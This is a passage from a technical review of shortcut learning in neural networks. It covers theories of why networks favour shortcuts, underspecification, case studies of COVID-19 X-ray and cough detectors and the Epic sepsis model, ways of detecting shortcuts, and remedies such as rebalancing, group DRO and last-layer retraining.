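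The team chose the settings for these runs using validation examples labelled for the shortcut. When they chose settings without such labels, the results for hair colour fell to 57.5% and 70.3%. Ordinary training was also sensitive to its settings. On hair colour, changing the step size and the penalty on large weights moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and the groups had similar losses in the best run. That fits the margin explanation. But even with the penalty, the models misclassified about a fifth of the hardest photographs and 30% of the hardest comments, so either the penalty controls margins imperfectly or something else contributes.

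### The patterns a network learns fastest

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that training prefers shortcuts partly because training on one example also changes a network's output on similar examples. For example, most waterbirds in a set of bird photographs might have water behind them. A correction that raises the "waterbird" score of one picture with water also raises it for the others. Most of these pictures show waterbirds, so the corrections reinforce each other. Corrections that depend on finer differences between birds may have less in common, in which case they add up more slowly.

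The neural tangent kernel, the NTK of the title, is a table of these influences: for every pair of examples, it records how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. From this table, mathematicians can divide the network's outputs on the whole dataset into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, such that correcting the error in one pattern leaves the rest alone. One pattern might be roughly "high for water, low for land". Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how strongly the corrections reinforce each other. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error that remains in a pattern after training for a time t is

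error(t) = error(0) · e^(−ηλt),

where η is the step size. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then by the time 1% of the error remains in the faster pattern, 63% remains in the slower one.

For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that patterns tied to large clusters of similar examples have large eigenvalues. A shortcut creates such clusters. In their bird dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, so "waterbird on water" is a far larger cluster than "waterbird on land". *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has a related result for regression, linking the simplicity of a spurious feature to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix describing how the feature varies.

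Speed alone would again be only a head start. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculated the weight that each cluster's direction has once training on squared error has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the size of the weight is

w = π·m / (s + π·m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average scatter of examples around their centres. With m = 1 and almost no scatter (s = 0.001), a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 1.00 and one with 5% gets 0.98. With s = 0.1 the weights are 0.82 and 0.33. Scatter makes this difference because any weight on a direction adds random variation to the scores of all examples, while the benefit goes only to the examples in that cluster. For a small cluster the benefit rarely justifies a large weight.

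This preference doesn't depend on large margins. Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty on the squared score gets stronger, the weights approach the proportions that squared error would give, which still favour the large clusters. If the network already trains on squared error, the penalty doesn't change the proportions at all.

The result is compatible with the success of margin control in the artificial task, because the stable feature there has no scatter. It is exactly +1 or −1, so a linear model trained with squared error would also use it alone. In Lim and colleagues' clusters every direction has scatter, so the best linear rule under squared error gives the shortcut some weight. As with the portable scanner, the shortcut compensates for what the model can't read reliably from the stable feature. Real photographs probably have similar scatter, which may be one reason margin control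 helped with them but did not solve the problem.

The proofs cover only linear networks and bell-shaped clusters. For other networks the evidence is experimental and less clear. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on the birds and found that its test answers matched a "shortcut label" about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%, with or without the penalty. The gap is small, and they had worked out the shortcut label from the network's own test predictions, which makes a close match less surprising.

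Another of their experiments shows that a network's starting weights can affect whether it relies on a shortcut. They trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied mostly on colour when it started from random weights, but mostly on the animal itself when it had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs.

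### Simple features and available features

Both theories so far use a linear model, so the stable feature is no more complicated in form than the shortcut, but in other cases it often is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied the tendency of training to find simple rules even when better ones are available. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, except in a tenth of the examples, where it was close to zero and gave no information about the class. The best rule based on this number was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers determined the class perfectly, but its range was divided into seven zones that alternated between the two classes, so a single threshold could not separate them.

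Networks trained without the first number learned the zones and reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples. Networks trained with it reached about 95%. Scrambling the first number reduced these networks to guessing, while scrambling the other 49 made no difference. Since their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, they had evidently memorised most of the ambiguous cases, much as the linear model memorised its exceptions.

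This is hard to reconcile with a general theory based on margins. Shah and colleagues' networks would have had larger margins if they had combined all 50 numbers, but they relied on the simple feature instead. Training provably approaches the largest margin for linear models, but these networks were not linear. Puli and colleagues reply that simplicity cannot explain their own example, where both features are equally simple. Both points seem right, which suggests that several mechanisms produce shortcuts and that no single change to the loss will remove them all.

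*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes features in more general terms. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To separate the two, the researchers drew a circle and a square in each picture, and each shape's colour partly predicted the label. When the circle was four times the size of the square, ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. To measure this excess, the researchers calculated how much a statistically optimal classifier would use each shape and subtracted that from the network's reliance, which left only the shortcut use that better prediction doesn't justify.

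Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts partly because they usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour, classifiers became better at recognising birds in the wrong habitat. They also proved, for a simplified case, that availability biases a network with a common non-linear unit but not a linear network. Lim and colleagues object that this proof assumes very little scatter within each class, and in their own formula the bias disappears under that condition.

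Availability also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that developers have used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. In the paper's simplified models, gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same time. Another experiment added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent learned the digit first and did better than Muon on test images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon did better on those test images.

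### What the final answer leaves open

These mechanisms also affect modular designs, because each trained stage is a network that can learn shortcuts. End-to-end training differs in that its loss depends only on the final answer, whichever cue produced it. Whether a fracture model learns to rely on the bone or the scanner then depends on the sizes of the features, the scatter in the data, the starting weights and the algorithm, none of which reflects knowledge of fractures. Margin control changes the outcome, but it uses no medical knowledge either.

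Developers can add such knowledge by also training the model on an intermediate step, as long as the shortcut predicts that step poorly. This wouldn't help in Puli and colleagues' task, because the stable feature is the same number as the label, so the shortcut predicts both equally well. The outline of a fracture is more useful, because knowing which scanner was used can help predict whether a patient has a fracture, but not where it runs. A network therefore can't learn to draw the outline from the scanner alone.

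## Why the failure appears only after deployment

A held-out test usually doesn't reveal a shortcut, because its examples contain the same cue as the training data.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients, half of whom are ill. Staff scanned 450 of the 500 ill patients with a portable scanner and 450 of the 500 healthy ones with a fixed scanner. Model D bases its answer on signs of the disease and correctly classifies 90% of patients at any hospital. Model S answers "ill" for every scan from the portable scanner and "healthy" for every scan from the fixed one. Both models score 90%. At another hospital, half the patients are again ill, but staff use whichever scanner is free. Model D still scores 90% there, but model S scores 50%.

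A larger held-out test wouldn't help tell the two models apart. With 1,000 patients, chance typically moves a score of 90% by up to two points either way, and with 100,000 patients by up to 0.2 points. The extra patients would only confirm more precisely that both models score 90%. Comparing the models patient by patient would be more useful. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 18% of the patients, and a radiologist could look through those cases for a pattern. But a developer who has trained only one model has nothing to compare it with.

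### Networks that differ only by chance

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently in use. Which model the developers get may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

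To measure the effect, the team trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed. They then ran a stress test, which measures how well a model performs under a specific change it should be able to handle. They degraded the test photographs, for example by coarsely pixelating them.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
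|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Two of these networks, picked at random, would typically differ by about 0.1 points on the standard test and by nearly 3 points on the pixelated one. The large fall in the average score reflects a weakness that all 50 networks share. Only the wider spread is evidence of underspecification, because the networks' scores on the standard test were too close to justify choosing one over another.

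Doing well on one stress test doesn't show that a model will work after deployment either. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out that a network's result on one kind of degraded image may not predict its result on another kind well. They also report a similar pattern in a much larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, when they varied the random seed in the final stage of training.

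The researchers found the same thing in medical models. Networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on pictures from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test. For networks that classify skin conditions, the seed affected accuracy on particular skin types while overall accuracy stayed stable. In a model that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, the seed changed how much the model relied on physiological information, such as the result of a blood test, and on operational information, such as when a doctor ordered the test. A model that relies on the timing of tests may do badly in a hospital with a different routine.

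Underspecification and shortcut learning are different problems, although they often occur together. Models D and S illustrate underspecification, because their equal scores on the held-out test give no basis for choosing between them. When a shortcut adds information, as the scanner could with the hip X-rays, a model that uses it scores higher on the test. Retraining with other seeds would reveal underspecification if some of the copies learned a different rule, but it might not reveal shortcut learning, because every copy could learn the same shortcut.

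### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the way these groups collected their data made shortcuts almost inevitable. They rebuilt the networks with a standard design and the same kinds of data.

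Their first dataset followed the usual practice. The COVID-19 cases came from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific articles and websites. Nearly all the other X-rays, 112,120 in total, came from one American hospital. Almost any difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. The other dataset looked safer because all its X-rays came from Spain's Valencia region. It combined 96,270 X-rays from one hospital with 1,596 from COVID-19 patients at several hospitals, although the two collections covered different periods.

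The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them both on held-out X-rays and on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Training data | Held-out X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The advantage over guessing fell by about half for the networks in the top row, from 0.49 to 0.26, and by about 60% for those trained on the Spanish data. Drawing all the images from one region did not solve the problem.

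A drop in performance on new data can have other causes, and the researchers tested two of them. They first tried simpler models, which might have resisted the shortcuts, and found the same gap. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the architecture had limited impact, while better data had a large one. The researchers also considered whether the labels differed in meaning. Authors tend to publish X-rays in which the disease is visible, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. When the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC on the other dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

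The researchers then looked for the cues by making saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image corners, the diaphragm, and the small letters that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections.

A saliency map only suggests which cue a network uses, so the team edited X-rays to test the suggested cues. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size raised it more in only four of 1,000 trials. For the patient with COVID-19, the marker swap lowered the estimate but did not change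 the network's diagnosis. The team also copied a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection. The estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

These edits involved only a few images, and swapping markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted made no significant difference. The edits show that the network could use the markers and the position of the shoulders, but they don't measure how much either contributed to its overall score.

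The team also trained an image generator to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like those of patients with it, and the reverse. When the original networks received the altered images, their AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.14 or below, so they usually ranked the images in the wrong order. The generator had changed the side markers and the edges of the images, but also the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, so the networks probably used both kinds of feature.

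### When the outside data contain the shortcut too

Testing on the other dataset revealed a problem, but the AUC of 0.76 did not measure how much the networks had learned about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts can work in both datasets. In the invented example, model S would score 90% again at any hospital that also used its portable scanner mostly for ill patients.

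A shortcut can raise the outside score only if the network still recognises the cue in the outside data and the cue is still associated with the same diagnosis. The patients' position in the image met both conditions, and so did their sex. Networks could recognise sex in both datasets, and in each dataset the share of men was about eight percentage points higher in the COVID-19 collection than in the other collection. A model that used only sex would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.54 in both datasets. Age would not have transferred, because the COVID-19 patients were on average older than the others in the first dataset and younger in the Spanish one.

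DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, since half of the advantage disappeared on outside data and shortcuts explained some of the rest, but they don't measure the remaining share. The patient's sex alone would account for little of it.

These networks probably harmed few patients. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, reported that several hospitals had installed at least one such system, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

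### COVID-19 in recorded voices

Other groups hoped to detect COVID-19 by sound, which would have let anyone with a phone test at home. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) collected coughs from 5,320 people through a website and proposed that a network could recognise infection even in people without symptoms. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that such methods might work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90.

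In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a much larger scale for the British government. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive, and fixed their analysis plan in advance. Their best network, which used recordings of a spoken sentence, reached an AUC of 0.846 on a random held-out test set.

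The problem came from how people entered the study. Many volunteers came from the national testing programme, where most people had taken a test because they felt ill. As a result, 96% of infected participants had symptoms, compared with an assumed 65% of infected people in the general population. Among uninfected participants, 27% had symptoms. In this sample, classifying everyone with symptoms as infected gives an AUC of 0.85, about the same as the network's. In the general population, the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.73.

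The network could therefore have achieved its entire score by detecting blocked noses or hoarse voices. To test whether it had learned anything more, the researchers built a test set that matched infected and uninfected people by age, gender and reported symptoms. The AUC fell to 0.619. Matching the training set as well raised it only to 0.635. Some of the remaining predictive power may have come from differences that the team had not recorded.

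Symptoms are less obviously a shortcut than the side markers, because COVID-19 causes them. Coppock and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of the test. People can report a sore throat in a questionnaire, so a recording is useful only if it adds information. In a test set designed to resemble the general population, a model that used symptoms, age and gender had an AUC of 0.757, and adding the network's output raised it to 0.787. This difference is statistically clear but small, and the researchers concluded that the recordings had no more practical value for screening than reported symptoms.

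### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Hospitals widely used the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built it to warn staff about patients who might develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it independently on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the AUC was 0.63, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. If 7 in 100 patients develop sepsis, the model flags 18 of the 100, and only two or three of those 18 have sepsis.

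The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from the patient's record, so hidden layers can't have caused the failure. Poor performance at one hospital also doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the patients or the definition of sepsis may have differed from those in Epic's data. Abdelqader and colleagues note that developers can define sepsis by billing codes, doctors' notes or treatment, and that each choice produces a different model.

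Some evidence suggests that the model used a shortcut, however. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and antibiotics, and these orders appear in the record before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. A model can raise its score by detecting the doctors' suspicion from these orders, but an alert based on that suspicion gives them little new information. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, counted only the predictions that the model had made before doctors ordered a blood culture. On these, it did little better than guessing. Relying on doctors' orders resembles the kidney model's reliance on the timing of tests. It would also raise the model's score on an ordinary held-out test, because doctors' orders precede the diagnosis in those records too.

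Epic released a revised version in 2022, which relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The 0.63 result therefore describes the original model. But according to Abdelqader and colleagues, hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use.

Other failures in use have nothing to do with shortcuts. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an American program that assigned extra care to patients with high predicted health costs. It gave Black patients too little extra care because, at the same level of illness, less had been spent on them. The program may have predicted costs correctly, but costs were the wrong target. A sound model can also fail because its alerts arrive too late, or so often that nurses stop reading them.

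### Testing at another hospital

External validation tests a finished model on data from a place that contributed nothing to its training. It is the most direct way to find out before release whether a model that scores well will also perform well elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, of which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

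The review by Suleman and colleagues found a median loss of only about 0.03, far less than the COVID-19 networks lost. But it covers only six studies, which may not be typical. The reviewers excluded 211 papers during title and abstract screening because those papers reported no external validation, and developers who validate their models externally may also be more careful about their data.

One measure of a model's performance can also barely change while another changes a lot. A network for detecting neck fractures found 85% of them in the original test and 86% in older trauma patients, but its false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of patients without a fracture. The reviewers suggest that ageing bones or lower scan quality may explain this. Either could confuse even a network that looks only at bones, so a lower score on outside data does not prove that a network uses a shortcut.

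A model can score about as well at an outside hospital and still rely on a shortcut, as in the COVID-19 X-ray case. The choice of outside hospital therefore matters. If developers suspect that a model recognises the portable scanner, they learn most by testing it at a hospital that uses its scanners differently. Testing it at a dozen hospitals with the same routine would add little.

### Matching patients

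When no suitable hospital is available, developers can sometimes match patients within their own data so that the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis, as in the hip X-ray and voice studies. For example, if model S were tested on 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, all scanned with the portable scanner, it would classify all of them as ill and be right half the time.

Matching works only for cues that someone has recorded. A hospital database may list the scanner and the patient's age, but it rarely lists the style of the letters in the corner of the X-ray. Matching also leaves less data to test on. Coppock and colleagues' standard test set had 11,121 people, and the matched one had 1,814.

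Matching on a consequence of the disease, such as symptoms, also removes real evidence. The AUC of 0.619 measures how much information the recordings add to age, gender and symptoms. It doesn't predict how well the network would do in the general population, where symptoms are informative. This measure suits a screening tool that would compete with a questionnaire, but not a device meant to recognise symptoms in patients who can't describe them.

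### Hiding the evidence

Another approach removes the information the model should need and measures how well it still performs. A high score must then come from other information. For example, the hip-fracture model that received only hospital records predicted fractures without any image of the bone.

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, turned this idea into a method for predicting outside performance. They randomly rearranged the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys every shape but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. They did the same with the points of heart traces and the words and letters of medical notes. They then trained new models on the scrambled data. No doctor could diagnose anything from such data, so the researchers treated any success above guessing as a measure of the shortcuts available, and subtracted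 it:

estimated outside AUC = ordinary AUC − (AUC on scrambled data − 0.5)

The table shows some of their results:

| Data | Ordinary held-out AUC | AUC on scrambled data | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Heart traces | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, tested on another American collection | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
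| Average of all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average the estimate was much closer than the ordinary score, but it was far too low for the heart traces, and the ordinary score was closer for the CheXpert X-rays. Models trained on scrambled data averaged only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere, so the cues they had learned rarely worked in another place.

The method assumes that real evidence lies in shapes and order, but a diseased lung can make an X-ray lighter overall. The method also can't detect a shortcut that has a shape, such as a side marker, because scrambling destroys it along with the ribs. Success on scrambled data shows that a shortcut is available, but doesn't show that a model trained on intact images would use it.

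For multimodal models, which take both text and images, the corresponding test is to leave out the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) removed the images from medical exam questions and found that leading models still often chose the right answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly with the images and 65 without them, when guessing would give 20. The score of 80 is then a poor measure of how well the model can interpret a scan, because the images add only 15 correct answers.

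This doesn't necessarily mean the model has a shortcut, because the question may describe the patient's age, history and symptoms so fully that a good doctor could also answer without the scan. In that case, the flaw is in the exam, which can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that ignores it. Changing the image is more informative than removing it. Gu and colleagues also replaced some images with ones that made a different option correct, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. A model that relied on the images should have switched to the new answer.

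### Saliency maps and automatic detectors

The tests described so far require someone to suspect a cue or to find other data. A saliency map requires neither, so it is useful for generating suspicions. For example, it can highlight side markers that nobody had thought to check.

Researchers disagree about how reliable saliency maps are. DeGrave and colleagues discuss earlier work in which saliency maps for medical networks failed to highlight the diseased area. That could mean that the maps were wrong or that the networks had not relied on the diseased area. To check their own maps, they replaced the most highlighted 10% of pixels in 100 X-rays. This changed the network's output significantly more than replacing random pixels did, so the maps identified influential areas.

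Even an accurate map shows only where the influential pixels are. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be using the haziness of the tissue or the grain that a particular scanner leaves across the whole image. Maps are therefore good at revealing a cue like a letter in a corner, but not one that is spread across the image. Each map also covers only one image, and Janizek told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems became clear only over many.

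Automatic detectors can examine thousands of images at once. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 of them in one program. Most test whether the embeddings that a network computes from the images contain information about an attribute, such as the patient's sex, beyond what the diagnosis already implies.

The researchers first tried 12 detectors on artificial data in which they knew whether a shortcut was present. Three raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed all the false alarms, but the program would then have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five detectors responded to. Four of the 12 could never respond, because they need information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked.

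On real chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of 13 detectors indicated that the embeddings contained the patient's sex. Excluding the three that always give a positive result, the count was three to five of ten. Even complete agreement would not have proved that the networks used sex to make a diagnosis. Testing that requires changing the cue and checking whether the network's answer changes, as in the experiment with swapped side markers.

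## Removing shortcuts while keeping the model end-to-end

Developers who find a shortcut can often remove it without adding an intermediate step. If the scanner predicts the diagnosis only because of how one hospital uses it, they can train the network on a selection of X-rays in which the two are unrelated, so that using the scanner does much less to reduce training error. This may require only a record of which scanner took each X-ray, whereas the eye hospital's tissue maps required scans marked by hand. The network can also still use signs of disease that nobody has named. Networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned the stable feature as well, in which case retraining a small part of the network may be enough.

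Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images form four groups:

| | Land in the background | Water in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
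| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that recognised only the background would be right on 95% of these images. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy.

### Rebalancing the data

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data so that the background doesn't help predict the type of bird. Subsampling keeps all 56 images of waterbirds on land and a random 56 from each of the other groups, so half of the images of each bird type have water in the background. Reweighting keeps every image but draws equally often from each group, so each image of a waterbird on land appears in training about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

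Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling did at least as well as reweighting on Waterbirds, despite discarding 95% of the images. Reweighting is fragile because a large network can memorise the 56 rare images, after which showing them more often has little effect. Developers have to prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large weights. When these safeguards were removed, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points with reweighting but only 1.5 with subsampling.

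### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

In ordinary training, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation"), minimises a different quantity:

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The training program keeps a weight q for each group and repeats three steps:

1. It draws an example and computes the network's loss on it.
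2. It multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the network as in ordinary training, but multiplies the size of the adjustment by the group's weight.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22 before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.01. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in training until their losses fall to the level of the other groups.

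Memorisation also undermines group DRO. With standard settings, the networks classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, so every group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to balance. Worst-group accuracy on the test images was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. In a second task, recognising blond hair, both methods scored 41.1%. Raising the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds stopped the networks from fitting every training image. Ordinary training then did much worse on the rare group, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO's rose to 84.6%.

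### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features extracted by the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether shortcuts come from the features or from these final weights. They trained a network on birds that always appeared in front of the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds were shown on plain grey, almost the same as for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

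Their remedy follows from this result:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Select a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on the features of these images, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Even with 1.2 million images, the final step takes only minutes on one graphics processor, once the features have been computed.

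Networks don't always learn the features that a new last layer would need. The bird networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, a new last layer could still use the features to identify a harder digit or an item of clothing, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. If the digit was wrong in even 1% of the training examples, the new layer could identify cars and trucks too.

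### Results on Waterbirds, then and now

The table shows worst-group accuracy in the original experiments:

| Method | Tested by | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| Reweighting | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Reweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% |
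| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 92.9% |

The methods all end up between 87% and 93%, but their baselines from ordinary training range from 64% to 86%. The reported gain therefore depends heavily on how well each team tuned its baseline. Group DRO and last-layer retraining also lowered average accuracy by about four points. This is expected because the average was weighted towards images in which the background helps.

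Newer papers still compare against these scores. *SAGE* (2026) lists last-layer retraining at 92.9% and group DRO at 89.9%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) refines last-layer retraining by rescaling the features first, so that no feature has an advantage merely because it is large. This raised accuracy on Waterbirds.

A harder test removes the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree. This leaves two groups empty, so rebalancing is impossible. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, exceeded 90% in this setting by changing the network before training it on the task. They started from networks such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. CLIP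 turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the list for a scene is close to the sum of the lists for the object and the background. Zaazou and Thomas pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the lists, which leaves roughly the same background contribution for every object. They then trained the network to output that average for the object on any background. Their birds and landscapes came from the same collections as Waterbirds, which probably helped, although they also report gains on real photographs from other sources.

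### What developers must know in advance

Subsampling, reweighting and group DRO require a label for the shortcut on every training image. Last-layer retraining requires such labels only for its small balanced set. Zaazou and Thomas need no labels for the background, but they have to know that the background is the problem and have outlines of some objects. Outlines of 50 objects were nearly enough.

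Other methods guess which images are exceptions to the shortcut. For example, some give more weight to images that a briefly trained network gets wrong. But developers still have to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and they need group labels to choose them by worst-group accuracy. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy instead, every method they tested lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. Margin control also did worse without group labels.

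Some outside knowledge is unavoidable. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature is stable, as in the pictures of stars and moons.

If developers know about only some of the shortcuts, correcting those can also make diagnoses worse for some patients. In Alavi's simplified model, each cue adds its strength to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. Suppose signs in the lungs have strength 2, the scanner 3 and the side marker 1.5. For a patient whose scanner points to the wrong answer but whose marker points to the right one, the score is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the diagnosis is right. If developers remove only the marker's influence, the score falls to −1 and the diagnosis becomes wrong. Removing only the scanner's influence would instead make the diagnosis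 right for every patient, because the lung signs outweigh the marker. In this model, correcting a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can harm a group that the model used to classify correctly.

Alavi also tried to automate the search, using language and image models to propose shortcuts and edit them out of training pictures. This beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than exact edits. The edits need checking, because in one simulation with noiseless data and 1,000 examples, a single edit that altered the object itself reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

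### Scale and varied data

Training on a vast and varied collection might make all this unnecessary, since few cues would predict the answer everywhere. Pretraining does seem to help when a cue is imperfect. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of objects and tested classifiers on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class. The researchers compared small networks trained from scratch with simple classifiers trained on fixed features, most of them from pretrained networks:

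| How often texture matched the class in training | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 31% | 57% |
| 75% | 9% | 45% |
| 100% | 0% | 11% |

The fixed features preserved most of the accuracy when the texture indicated the correct label 75% of the time, but not when it always did. Feature quality also varies widely. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trained classifiers on features from four pretrained networks. Ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84%, even though the analysis excluded 33 of the 200 runs, which had especially low scores.

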